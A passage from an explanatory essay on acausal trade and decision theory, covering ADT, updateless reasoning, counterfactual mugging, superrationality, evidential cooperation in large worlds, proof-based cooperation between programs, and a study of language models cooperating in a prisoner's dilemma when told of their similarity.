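which is highest when y is 1. That is the pre-existence deal. If she values statues only in worlds that contain her, her expected gain is

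q² × y − q × y²/2,

which is highest when y is q. That is Armstrong's deal between existing agents.

The physically selfish Sleeping Beauty is an agent of the latter kind, since she places no value on a world that contains only Snow White. So Armstrong's account of trade is consistent with ADT if all the traders treat worlds without them as she does. But Ada wants statues wherever they are. If someone's will leaves money for statues, she evidently cares about a world that no longer contains her, and it would be strange if she didn't also care about statues in a world where she had never lived. Goals like Ada's are among the easiest to trade, and ADT as Armstrong defines it seems to recommend that agents with such goals honour the pre-existence deal.

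Armstrong could reply that his consistency principle lets an agent commit her future self only if both have the same preferences, which Ada and Bruno don't. He could also reply that, for agents who aren't copies, ADT offers only practical advice about how to gain by cooperating, and Ada gains nothing by paying for insurance she no longer needs. A footnote in his paper also questions whether John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society, can extend to not knowing whether they exist.

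These replies avoid a contradiction, but they measure Ada's gain with probabilities that take her existence into account, which ADT was supposed to do without. Ignoring all the worlds without her has the same effect as using those probabilities, because her expected gain of q² × y − q × y²/2 is q times qy − y²/2, the amount an updating agent would calculate. Benja Fallenstein, who wrote a simple formal version of UDT, showed more generally that if an agent's choices can't affect whether it exists, giving zero utility to worlds without it leads to the same decisions as updating on its existence.

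### When a choice affects who gets to choose

Fallenstein also argued that updating can go badly wrong when an agent's choice does affect whether it is there to choose. In one example, Omega wakes a woman in 2100 after decades in suspension and hands her a button that will do her terrible harm if she presses it. Omega explains that either humanity is flourishing and Omega predicted that she would press the button, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that she wouldn't. In any other case, she would have woken up without being offered a button.

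Suppose the two futures were equally likely beforehand and Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time. If she updates on having the button, she concludes that humanity is 99% likely to be flourishing if she presses it and 1% likely if she doesn't. She therefore presses it, sacrificing herself for humanity. But her choice doesn't influence humanity's fate, only which future she gets the button in and whether she suffers. Under the prior, humanity has a 50% chance of flourishing whether or not she presses, so an updateless agent doesn't press.

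Keeping the prior probabilities and giving zero utility to worlds where she isn't offered the button leads to the same mistake. It also makes the choice of zero matter. Adding the same amount to every utility normally changes nothing, but here it can determine whether she would rather be offered the button.

This is a strong objection to one way of updating, but not to every way. A causal decision theorist could update on having the button and still not press it, because she knows that pressing it won't help anyone. One reader asked whether the case differs in principle from the smoking lesion, where EDT also favours an act because of what it is evidence for. The objection also doesn't directly affect Armstrong's model, since Ada's generosity has no influence on whether she exists.

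The case would be different if someone had created Ada only because he predicted that she would honour the deal. If she were going to refuse because she already exists, he wouldn't have created her. Armstrong's "too late" is much less convincing here, since his own reason for taking one box is that a prediction already made can still depend on how one decides.

### Could one be the prediction?

The simulation exception might also apply more widely than Armstrong intends. In counterfactual mugging, suppose that after heads, Omega predicts your choice by simulating you being told that the coin landed tails. Exactly one person then hears "tails" whichever way the coin lands, so halfers and thirders can agree that you have a 50% chance of being the simulation. Paying is then worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, even to an updating causal decision theorist, provided the simulation cares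 how much money the person outside gets.

The same applies to insurance. Suppose the coin creates either Ada or Bruno. If Bruno exists, he simulates an Ada who believes she exists, and he makes statues only if the simulated Ada makes gardens. When Ada finds herself deciding, there is a 50% chance she is in Bruno's simulation. Honouring the deal is then worth 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, the same as before the toss.

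Cooper and colleagues mention an argument that would extend this to predictors who don't simulate anyone. Perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves. An agent might then treat a prediction that always matches what it does as an exact copy of itself. Armstrong used to think it shouldn't matter whether Omega simulates an agent or predicts it in some other way, but he rejects this in *Acausal Trade*. He has to, because otherwise every accurate prediction of an agent would be an exception to his argument.

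Fallenstein's views moved in the opposite direction. In 2010, Fallenstein discussed a counterfactual mugging in which the coin was tossed a million years ago, and Omega would have made the sky green if it had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had a reason to commit to paying, and Fallenstein concluded against paying. This argument is much the same as Armstrong's argument about existence.

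Fallenstein later changed position, partly because of the idea of a "logical zombie", a mathematically possible person whose experiences never occur. If the sky had been green, the people who now see a blue one would have been logical zombies. Omega could still have predicted their decision, and the prediction would have had real effects. These possible people would also reason, "I am having experiences, so I exist." If real people refuse to pay for this reason, the possible ones do too, and real people in a green-sky world would not get the reward.

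Fallenstein considered logical zombies a useful concept but didn't claim they were likely to be real. Someone who sides with Armstrong can reply that a merely possible Ada isn't mistaken about her existence, because nobody is there to be mistaken. Still, the Ada in Bruno's calculations would give every argument that the real Ada can give for her own existence.

### From ten deciders to one mugging

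Many people who would refuse to pay Omega find Psy-Kosh's charity case persuasive. In July 2026, a LessWrong contributor showed how to turn one problem into the other by changing a single number.

Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin and offers you a deal that wins $5 if it landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. Omega asks whether you accept with probability t after tails and 1 − t after heads, and your choice applies even if Omega doesn't ask you. Under the prior, accepting has an expected value of 1/2 × $5 − 1/2 × $1 = $2, whatever t is. If you update on being asked, the probability of tails becomes t, and the expected value becomes $5 × (1 − t) − $1 × t.

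| Chance of being asked after tails | Value by the prior | Value after updating on being asked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 | $2 |
| 90% | $2 | −$0.40 |
| 99% | $2 | −$0.94 |
| 100% | $2 | −$1 |

To make the 90% case precise, the post imagines ten identical copies with a shared bank account. Nine of them get a green marble if the coin lands tails, and one does if it lands heads. The copies with marbles decide for all ten. This has the same structure as Psy-Kosh's problem, except that accepting here corresponds to "nay" there. When t reaches 100%, the problem becomes counterfactual mugging.

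Fallenstein had already called Psy-Kosh's problem the "probably counterfactual mugging" and given it more extreme numbers. A coin has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. If it does, Omega asks each of a million people to name a side; if it lands tails, Omega asks only one of them, chosen at random. They avoid a disaster only if everyone who is asked names the side that came up. Anyone who updates on being asked will think heads about a thousand times more likely than tails. If they all name heads for this reason, they avoid the disaster 0.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% if they all stick to the prior and name tails.

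Anyone who would accept the deal at 99% but refuse at 100% has to explain why, because the updated values are nearly the same. An agent who follows DiGiovanni's updating view and hasn't committed herself avoids this problem, since she refuses whenever t is above 5/6. Armstrong can reply that the two cases differ. At 99%, there may be a heads world in which someone accepts the deal and makes money. At 100%, nobody is asked after heads, and Omega has to rely on a prediction. This difference supports his position only if being Omega's prediction doesn't count as being in the heads world.

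### How much to care about worlds that didn't happen

Paul Christiano, who favours EDT without updating, treats the remaining disagreement as a question about values or identity. In one of his examples, you are split into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate worlds. If A presses a button, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses it, nothing happens. Before either knows which copy it is, pressing has an expected value of 1/2 × (−$1) + 1/2 × $2 = $0.50, so both press. Once A learns which copy it is, a selfish A will no longer press, but an A who still cares about B will.

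Any two agents could gain by committing to care about each other. Christiano points out that A and B are unusually well placed to do so because they start out the same, which makes it clear what a fair agreement would be. Ada and Bruno, however, have never been the same agent, and each knows its own goal from the start.

Christiano agrees that it feels strange to give up real money for the other copy if only one of them exists. But he suspects the word "exist" causes the confusion. If B receives money because of what A decides, it is hard to say in what sense A doesn't exist.

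Wei Dai suggested that an agent might care somewhat less about worlds in which it doesn't exist, without being completely indifferent to them. Such an agent might still pay Omega $100 for the chance of $10,000, but not for the chance of $101. The same idea gives a range of possible trades between Ada and Bruno. Suppose each exists with probability q, independently, and each gives worlds without itself a weight w between 0 and 1. The best amount for each to give is then

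q + (1 − q)w.

If q is 0.1, each gives 0.1 when w is 0, as in Armstrong's deal, and 1 when w is 1, as in the pre-existence deal. When w is 1/2, each gives 0.55.

This makes Christiano's suggestion more precise, but w depends on more than what Ada wants. She could care equally about statues in every world that might be real and still give no weight to a world she knows isn't real. One reader of Dai's work on UDT took this position, saying he didn't care what happened in possible worlds other than his own, so he might as well update. Someone who wants Ada to honour the deal has to explain why she should put real effort into Bruno's gardens in return for statues that nobody will ever make. The justification under UDT is that the policy was best by the prior, but this won't persuade anyone who doubts that the prior should still govern her choice.

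Dai observes that most agents may descend from ones that made themselves updateless, but this doesn't settle the dispute either. An agent already knows that it exists when it makes itself updateless, so the commitments its descendants carry out won't include insurance against its own non-existence.

The case is different for agents built to be updateless from the start. Suppose a founder who values statues and gardens equally is about to toss a coin to decide whether to build Ada or Bruno. She can design whichever agent she builds to do some work for the other's goal. Armstrong's argument doesn't count against this, because she exists before the toss and can still insure against the outcome.

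## Third dispute: does my decision say anything about a stranger's?

A causal decision theorist thinks Ada should make statues because nothing she does can reach Bruno's universe, so her choice can't change what he makes. Whatever he makes, she gets one more statue by making her own. Ada already knows that someone who could see into both universes, and who cared only about statues, would tell her to make statues whatever Bruno was doing.

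This argument is stronger against trade with a stranger than against cooperation with a copy. Leslie answered Lewis that exact doubles cannot choose differently, so there is no point in considering outcomes in which they do. That answer doesn't apply to Ada and Bruno, because he could make statues for her while she makes her own. The causal theorist asks why she shouldn't hope for that and act accordingly.

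Ada also can't rely on a resolution made in advance. A causal theorist would recommend one only if it could influence the other agent, and Ada could never have influenced Bruno. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, rejects CDT but agrees that such resolutions don't extend to agents elsewhere in the universe. He also cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

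Critics add that acting on correlations leads to foolish choices elsewhere, such as giving up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Oesterheld replies that in cases like this something outside the agent's reasoning causes the correlation, whereas cooperators choose alike because similar reasoning leads to similar conclusions. This is a fair distinction, but it means Ada can learn from her own choice only about agents who decide for the same reasons as she does.

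### Supposing the impossible

FDT is meant to draw this distinction by counting only what depends on the output of the agent's decision function. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that it fails. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions.

Under FDT, Ada has to suppose that the theory recommends trading and then that it recommends refusing, and one of these suppositions is mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to evaluate the false one. Schwarz points out that mathematicians suppose false things all the time in proofs by contradiction and accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if Ada reasoned like this, she could conclude both that Bruno would trade and that he would refuse. If she doesn't draw these conclusions, her probabilities become incoherent,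 because she is still certain of axioms that rule out what she is supposing.

Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT has a different output in one problem may hold its output in another problem fixed. Exact copies can ignore this question because they face the same problem, but Ada and Bruno face different ones. She has to decide what to do with good soil when she wants statues, and he has to decide what to do with stone when he wants gardens. Even if both follow FDT perfectly, the theory doesn't settle whether his output would change if hers did.

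Schwarz would get agents to cooperate by changing what they want. In his example, two clones in a prisoner's dilemma can confess or stay silent. If one of them cared about the other's sentence as much as her own, staying silent would never be worse than confessing and might be better, so she could follow CDT and stay silent. Ada would likewise make gardens if she valued a garden more than a third as much as a statue. But she would then make them whether or not Bruno made anything for her, so she would be acting from generosity rather than trading.

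### How strong the link must be

Suppose that cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other agent b, and that the other faces the same choice. Let p₁ be the probability that the other cooperates if she does, and p₀ the probability that it cooperates if she doesn't. Under EDT, cooperating is worth p₁b − c and refusing is worth p₀b. Writing r for the difference p₁ − p₀, she should cooperate when

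rb > c.

Biologists call this inequality Hamilton's rule, where r measures how closely two animals are related. A causal theorist assigns the same probability that the other agent will cooperate whatever she does herself, so her r is always zero.

In Lewis's two rooms, c is $1,000 and b is $1,000,000, so r has to be above 0.001. For Ada, c is one statue and b is three, so r has to be above 1/3. If the two agents decide alike with probability p whichever option one of them takes, then r = 2p − 1. These are therefore the same thresholds as earlier, when p had to be above 0.5005 in Lewis's case and 2/3 in Ada's.

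Ada's choice should depend on r, not on how likely Bruno is to cooperate overall. If she is 95% sure that he will make statues for her whatever she does, r is zero and she should keep her own. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that he will make them if she trades and a 2% chance if she doesn't, r is 0.38 and she should trade, even though he probably won't make them.

### Finding the one rational answer

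In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational agents have a very high r with one another. In a version of his example that Oesterheld uses, twenty people receive a letter saying that they were all chosen for their rationality and asking them to reply with C or D, without talking to each other. Replying C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and replying D gives the person who replies $5. Everyone cares only about their own money. They each get $5 if all of them reply D and $38 if all of them reply C.

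Hofstadter argued that the problem in the letter has one rational answer, just as schoolchildren who work out 507 divided by 13 all get the same result. A participant who works out that C is rational can conclude that the others will work this out too. He called this "superrationality". A participant gives up $5 and could receive $38, so the threshold for r is low, at about 0.13.

A participant can't use the argument to get special treatment. Oesterheld imagines a man called Dennis who concludes that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other participants have no reason to conclude the same, though each could make up a similar policy with their own name in it.

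The weak point is the assumption that everyone will find the same answer, because people still disagree about which answer is rational. Twenty followers of Lewis would all reply D, and each could correctly predict that the others would too. ADT agents also assume that they will decide alike, but they accept this assumption because accepting it makes it true. Hofstadter thought that rational agents would decide alike whether or not they assumed it. An agent can use this stronger claim only if it knows that its counterpart is rational in his sense.

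Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, since there is usually nobody to certify that everyone is rational. He also shows how easily knowledge can destroy the link between participants' decisions. Suppose a participant is about to mail C when a postal clerk with an excellent record of predicting replies tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will send D. If she believes him, she learns almost nothing more about their replies from her own, so she switches to D. If the clerk tells everyone something similar, nearly all of them will send D. They could avoid this by resolving in advance to ignore such predictions.

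People on Earth usually know a fair amount about the people they deal with, so Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few uses here. He expects it to matter more between civilisations that know nothing about each other's choices.

### Cooperation in a large universe

In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and has already eliminated most of the suffering within reach. It can reduce suffering a little more, which is worth 1 to it, or do something worth 100 to agents with other goals, such as creating a happy society that produces interesting art. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art has plenty of it but has neglected suffering that would be easy to relieve. If they are equally well placed to help each other, r only has to be above 0.01 for helping to be the better choice.

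The agents don't have to help each other in pairs. An agent may help some who can never help her and receive help from others she cannot help. It also isn't necessary for most agents to take part. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents are completely uncorrelated with a given cooperator. If that leaves a billion others, and her cooperation raises each one's probability of cooperating by one percentage point, she can expect ten million more cooperators.

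Treutlein's formal model of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) assumes that agents follow EDT, share a prior over what kinds of agents exist, and can commit to a compromise once and for all. It treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem, although the agents don't actually bargain. The model doesn't specify what makes agents' decisions dependent or how an agent could tell whether they are. Treutlein proves that if the decisions are independent, the only equilibrium is for all agents to pursue their own goals.

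Even when players' decisions are perfectly correlated, so that either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, cooperating may not be the better choice. In one of Treutlein's examples, each player has one of two goals with equal probability. Cooperating produces 2 for each goal, and defecting produces 3 for one's own goal and nothing for the other. With two players, cooperation is worth 4 to each and defection is worth 3 + 1/2 × 3 = 4.5, because there is a 1/2 chance that the other player has the same goal and also produces 3 for it. Cooperation is better with four or more players. With ten, for example, cooperation is worth 20 and defection is worth 3 + 9 × 1/2 × 3 = 16.5. (Treutlein's figures of 22 and 18 are for eleven players.)

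A large population doesn't guarantee that trading is worthwhile, though, because Ada wants statues wherever they are. If her decision to trade is evidence that more Brunos will make statues, it is also evidence that more Adas will stop making them. Suppose there are a billion of each. Her trading raises the probability that each Bruno trades by 1 percentage point, but it raises the probability for each of the other Adas by 10, because they are more like her. In expectation, 10 million more Brunos trade and make 30 million statues, while 100 million more Adas trade and give up 100 million, for a net loss of 70 million statues.

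In a universe with equal and very large numbers of Adas and Brunos, she should trade only if her r with the Brunos is more than a third of her r with the other Adas. Making the universe even bigger doesn't lower this threshold. Treutlein mentions that agents may be more doubtful about cooperation from those with other goals than from their own kind. DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. He considers this a key reason to doubt that such cooperation should guide humans or early AIs, and probably advanced superintelligences too.

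Oesterheld doubts that agents are correlated only with near-copies, since agents with any values can use the same decision theory. That is true, but sharing a theory is only part of what makes two agents choose alike. A near-copy of Ada is also deciding whether to give up a statue, with the same temptations and the same soil as Ada. Bruno's decision resembles Ada's only if both describe their options as "trade" and "refuse".

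ECL seems to need less than an ADT linking does. Ada needs only an estimate of how her choice bears on other agents' choices, while a linking requires her to find someone who accepts a particular premise. But Treutlein doubts that agents can always form this estimate before they choose. Bruno's choice depends on his estimate of how Ada will respond to him, and Ada's choice depends on her estimate of how Bruno will respond to her, so each is already making choices while working out what to believe. That brings ECL closer to ADT, in which agents can choose among several beliefs, each of which would come true if they adopted it.

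### Programs that read each other's code

Two programs that can read each other's source code don't need estimates. The simplest cooperative program that Levine (2026) describes in *Math for AI Safety* is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a program whose code differs only in spacing, even though the two work the same way.

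FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice seems to depend on the other's being settled first. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. For any sentence S, if such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

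If the sentence "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making the sentence true. The system can prove this from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the sentence itself, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the system proves nothing false about what the programs do.

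A real program can't search forever. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch showed that two FairBots also cooperate if they search only proofs up to a certain length, provided that limit is large enough. Levine reports that how large it must be is still an open problem, and that other researchers have checked this kind of cooperation in the proof language Lean.

Critch argues that distant civilisations would also do better to reason about each other than to simulate each other. If Ada simulates Bruno, she has to simulate him simulating her, and so on. An argument can refer to itself without this regress. Write x for "both cooperate" and □x for "x is provable", and suppose both agents cooperate if they can prove that □x implies x. The proof of x is then very short:

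1. If x is true, then "□x implies x" is true as well.
2. So if x is provable, "□x implies x" is provable.
3. If that is provable, both agents cooperate. So □x implies x.
4. Step 3 is itself a proof that □x implies x.
5. Both agents can find that proof, so they cooperate.

Simulation doesn't have to go on forever either. A program can cooperate without running its opponent 5% of the time, and otherwise run its opponent and copy the opponent's move. Two such programs stop after an average of twenty levels and always cooperate. Critch's point is therefore mainly about efficiency, and searching for proofs can be very slow too.

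This method doesn't answer Lewis, because the link between the programs is causal. The other program reads FairBot's code, so a person who submits FairBot affects what that program does. Ada and Bruno cannot read anything about each other. Critch expects civilisations in their position to look for norms that almost any reasoner would support, such as asking for consent before entering someone else's territory. They might then need to know less about particular counterparts, but they would also lose the guarantee that makes FairBot safe to use.

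| Basis for cooperation | Why the decisions go together | What an agent must know about its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| ADT linking | Both accept a premise that comes true if they accept it | That it will accept the same linking |
| Superrationality | Both work out the one rational answer | That it is rational in the same sense |
| ECL | Similar reasoning gives similar results | Roughly how many agents reason alike, and what they want |
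| Mutual proof | Each proves what the other will do | Its source code |

### Estimating r for a stranger

For an exact copy in the same situation, r is 1. For a stranger, r can't be larger than the probability that he is the kind of agent whose choice varies with Ada's. Suppose Ada thinks there is a 5% chance that Bruno has considered acausal trade and takes it seriously. If he does, she thinks her decision to trade makes him 60 percentage points more likely to trade; if he doesn't, it makes no difference. Then r is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and trading is worthwhile only if b is more than 33 times c. Lewis's payoffs easily meet this condition, but Ada's fall far short.

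A negative r is also possible, and would make cooperating a sign that the stranger will defect. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely to be common. Someone who learns that one randomly chosen agent cooperated would normally raise her estimate of how many others do. Negative correlation is also limited mathematically. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. Counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is about −0.0025 for a hundred agents.

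It is harder to see how anyone could check an estimate of r, because r compares what Bruno would do if Ada traded with what he would do if she refused, and she will do only one of these. Even if she later learned what he did, she wouldn't know what he would have done in the other case. Two agents could therefore agree about everything either of them will observe and still disagree about r. Forecasters of ordinary events improve by finding out when they were wrong, which Ada can't do. If she and Bruno both decide that r is too low and refuse to trade, neither will discover that they could both have had three times as much.

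### Telling language models how alike they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models cooperate more when told that their opponent is similar to them. They gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a similarity score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, and ran each case ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o cooperated in some runs and defected in others at every score.

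The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and hardly ever about the total for both players. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Some models took the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice, but r also depends on what the opponent would do otherwise. A score of 60% gives an r of 0.6 if the opponent would otherwise defect, as these models usually assumed, but only 0.2 if it would otherwise make the opposite choice.

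The experiment measures how the models behave, not which decision theory is correct. The scores in this test didn't measure anything, and in later tests Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to signals that were pure noise. A model may cooperate because it has learned Hofstadter's argument from its training data, whether or not the argument is sound. GPT 5.4 mini defected against an opponent described as 100% similar, as Lewis would have done.
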